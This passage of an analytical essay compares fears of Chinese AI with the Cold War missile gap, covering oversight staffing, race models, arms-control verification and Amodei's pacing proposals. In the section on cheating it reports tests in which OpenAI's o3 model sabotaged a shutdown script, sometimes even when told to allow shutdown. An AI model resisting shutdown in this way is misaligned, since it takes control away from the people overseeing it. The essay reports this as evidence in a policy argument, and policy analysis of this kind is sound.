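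There is some evidence of weaker oversight. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The figure comes from a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The vacancies are consistent with a decision to test less because of China, but also with trouble hiring or a loss of interest in the office.

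Officials also continue to say what a rival "could" do, as McElroy did in his 1959 testimony. In August 2026 a Pentagon official named Michael said that China could overtake the United States in the technology race and endanger its military superiority, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency with an interest in reporting American fears, so it is a weak source for his exact words.

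The best example of an estimate affecting policy is one that may have encouraged talks rather than raised military requirements. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. He said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Bessent may have been giving a flattering reason for a decision made on other grounds. If he meant it, though, a low estimate of China made the government more willing to talk, and a high one might have made it refuse.

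Officials in these cases did not publicly use an estimate of Chinese AI to calculate how much of anything was needed, as McNamara did with estimates of Soviet missiles. They mostly decided first, or for other reasons, and mentioned China as well. This is not conclusive, because McNamara's memoranda were secret when he wrote them, and someone in the Pentagon may be writing similar ones now.

### The warnings

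Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, set up two of the Pentagon's main AI organizations, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. In December 2023, he told senators that exaggerated claims about AI, and uncertainty about what other countries' militaries could actually do with it, were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation" (Shanahan, 2023, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*). Leaders in Washington and Beijing were convinced that the other side was moving fast, and he feared that each would rush untested and possibly unsafe systems into service.

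Shanahan describes the same process as in the bomber and missile gaps, though he does not mention either in this testimony. He wanted the intelligence agencies to keep an up-to-date comparison of American, Chinese and Russian AI, including how each country's armed forces were organizing themselves to use it. That remedy would also have been appropriate in 1958. From his own experience, he thought the Chinese military was finding it as hard as the Pentagon to spread AI through its forces.

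He also asked for much more money for military AI and said the United States could not risk slowing down. These recommendations are consistent with his warning, since a country can spend more and still test properly. But he gave no figure for how much would be enough. He compared AI funding with the Pentagon's own rhetoric and the pace of private companies, neither of which depends on what China has.

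In a 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl compared concerns about rival AI to the missile gap and called the American response to that gap mistaken. They warned that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons, and they were skeptical of talk in Washington of an "AI gap" with China. They wrote that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of chips and the most influential research, and that more than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed after graduating.

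Their warning has held up better than their reassurance. Those advantages were all in the inputs to AI, and Chinese companies still produced models only months behind American ones.

Belfield and Ruhl also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fairly easily fake progress in AI. Others may then spend heavily trying to match a capability that nobody has. Khrushchev successfully faked progress in missiles for about four years. Faking progress in AI today would be difficult with an open-weight model, but much easier with a model that a government claims to be keeping secret, or with a film of drones that seem to be flying themselves.

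### Where the comparison breaks down

American and British officials have tested Chinese AI themselves. Someone who worries about it therefore has much better evidence than Symington or Alsop had for the missile gap, which did not exist.

A planner worried about rival AI could even be underestimating it. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that Americans compare the wrong things and that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million. An analyst who looked only at the best AI models would miss this, much as American analysts who were watching for ICBMs underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe.

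Using AI in hospitals or ports does not make an army stronger, so the size of China's military advantage, if it has one, remains unclear. But Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage depends on which military puts them to use faster and has better data from operations. A three-month lead in models could then disappear quickly.

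Klaassen and McDonald want more independent testing of AI in the United States because they think Americans will adopt AI widely only if they trust it. A high estimate of a rival can therefore lead a planner to raise safety standards if he thinks unsafe systems are holding his own side back.

Nobody would have built Minuteman missiles without a military reason, but AI companies also compete with one another for customers. Graylin writes that American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million, about one four-thousandth of that. If American intelligence halved its estimate of China's AI capabilities, the companies would still be competing, and they would probably still build most of the data centers.

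Yet AI companies can still benefit from competition with China. Graylin says that the loudest believers in a decisive race with China are AI laboratories and their investors, who want light regulation and public money. He disputes their argument that regulation would give China the lead, because China regulates its own AI companies heavily. The American companies resemble Convair in this respect, but Convair needed the government to buy its missile, while an AI company can mostly sell to other customers.

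### If the rival will cheat

In a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg accept that China is behind, both in its best models and in the hardware to run them. But they oppose any agreement to limit AI because they expect China to sign it and cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, while nobody in China could make the Communist Party obey it. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties.

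They also think verification is close to impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that the United States should deny chips and technology to its adversaries and develop AI "as quickly as possible".

Their argument about enforcement is serious, because an American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits and leaks by its own employees, while a Chinese company working for its government would risk much less. But the effect of cheating would depend on how much compute China could hide. Under Dean and Larsen's more careful scheme, inspectors could miss 6 percent of a country's compute, which for China would equal about 0.7 percent of the American total. An undeclared data center would be a bigger problem.

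Better intelligence would not change Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation. They already believe the United States is ahead and still want it to go as fast as it can. Their view depends on what they think the Chinese government wants, as Team B's view depended on what it thought the Soviets wanted.

Some of their own evidence weakens the case for haste. They cite estimates that American control of key technologies could last five to ten years, which would leave some time for caution. They also describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in seven. A military that wanted to rely on such systems would need to test them for longer.

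### Would better information help?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous, although the lesson of the missile gap seems to be that it makes a race safer. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The team with the most capability, after subtracting how much its care slows it down, wins. The less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of a disaster for everyone.

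The simplest version has two teams, each with a capability between 0 and 1. Each team also chooses a level of care, from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which makes it impossible. Suppose both teams think losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.5, because with more care it would win too rarely and with less its victories would be too dangerous. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent.

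If both teams know both capabilities, the leader risks losing if it takes more care than the size of its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a care level of 0.4, the other team can win by choosing a level slightly below 0.1. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the other team could then catch up only by taking no care at all.

| Leader's advantage | Care the leader takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
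| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.33 (the average) | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

On average, full information raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. It makes the race safer only if the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens one time in four.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more encouraging result. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are nearly level and abandon caution. Public information usually lowers the risk compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the team in front always wins, so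 the two results conflict less than they appear to.

Neither result justifies the missile gap estimates, because the teams in these models may be uncertain but are not systematically wrong. Suppose the leader in the simple model is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead. It chooses a care level of 0.1, and its mistake raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 percent. Correcting that mistake would make everyone safer, but correcting a leader that overestimates its lead would make it less careful.

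The models leave out the possibility of an agreement between the two sides, which Graylin considers. He suggests that the United States and China are more like two hunters than like prisoners who each gain by betraying the other. Together the hunters can catch a stag that feeds both for a month, while either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. In his example, a hunter should go for the stag if he thinks there is at least about a one in four chance that the other will join him. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that China prefers to take the hare while America waits for the stag, in which case no estimate of the odds would justify waiting. Graylin also thinks this may be true of the military side of the competition, but he points out that the two countries will meet again and can punish a betrayal, though they would have to notice it first.

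### How much of a lead can one spend?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. But companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which quotes and criticizes the passage. Amodei wrote that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

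Under this rule, an intelligence estimate directly sets the requirement. Published estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from two to nine months, so the longest permissible delay could vary more than fourfold, and a cautious planner would choose two months.

One of Amodei's later proposals shows how much this matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled this wait. They estimated that applying it to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That delay would use up a two-month lead but not a nine-month one.

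The comparison assumes that China continues at full speed while the Americans wait. But Chinese companies would slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models.

In Part 2, Amodei still assumes that somebody else would build powerful AI if the United States stopped. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his position is not quite a commitment to race whatever happens. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

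Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects the idea that there is any lead to give up. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that such objections rest on a misreading of China's capabilities.

Parrack thinks both sides should be measuring the lead in compute rather than in models. China could erase a few months' lead in models overnight by stealing the weights, but it could not steal nine times its own supply of chips. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's research compute with 29 percent of its own and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

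This way of calculating is more reassuring, but Parrack recognizes that the Chinese government could pool its companies' chips, while American companies might be unable to pool theirs. If China has one-ninth of the American total and puts all of it into one project, an American company with less than that would be behind.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that any lead of this kind is long enough. They think making the risks very small would take many years, so the United States needs an agreement with China. They would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious. They would resume only if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing, which would still require someone to estimate how slow that was.

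Bauschard asks what kind of lead matters, since a country might have the best model and still lack the factories to build drones or the people to use them. He thinks a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot stop, such as disabling the other's weapons with a cyberattack, and not because its model ranks one place higher. This test would produce better requirements than an instruction to stay ahead, which would only lead planners to ask for more. Planners who had to name the attack they feared could work out how to defend against it.

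Export controls in Amodei's plan, like missile silos in the 1960s, make it less dangerous to wait. But the controls work by holding China back, whereas silos protected American missiles without weakening Soviet ones. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. The Chinese commerce ministry dismissed his essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

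A ministry's complaint does not show what the Chinese military is asking for. Bauschard cites a more worrying possibility from a March 2025 report by the research arm of *Foreign Policy*. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American companies were close to AI as capable as people, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. They would be acting on their own estimate of American AI, which could be wrong.
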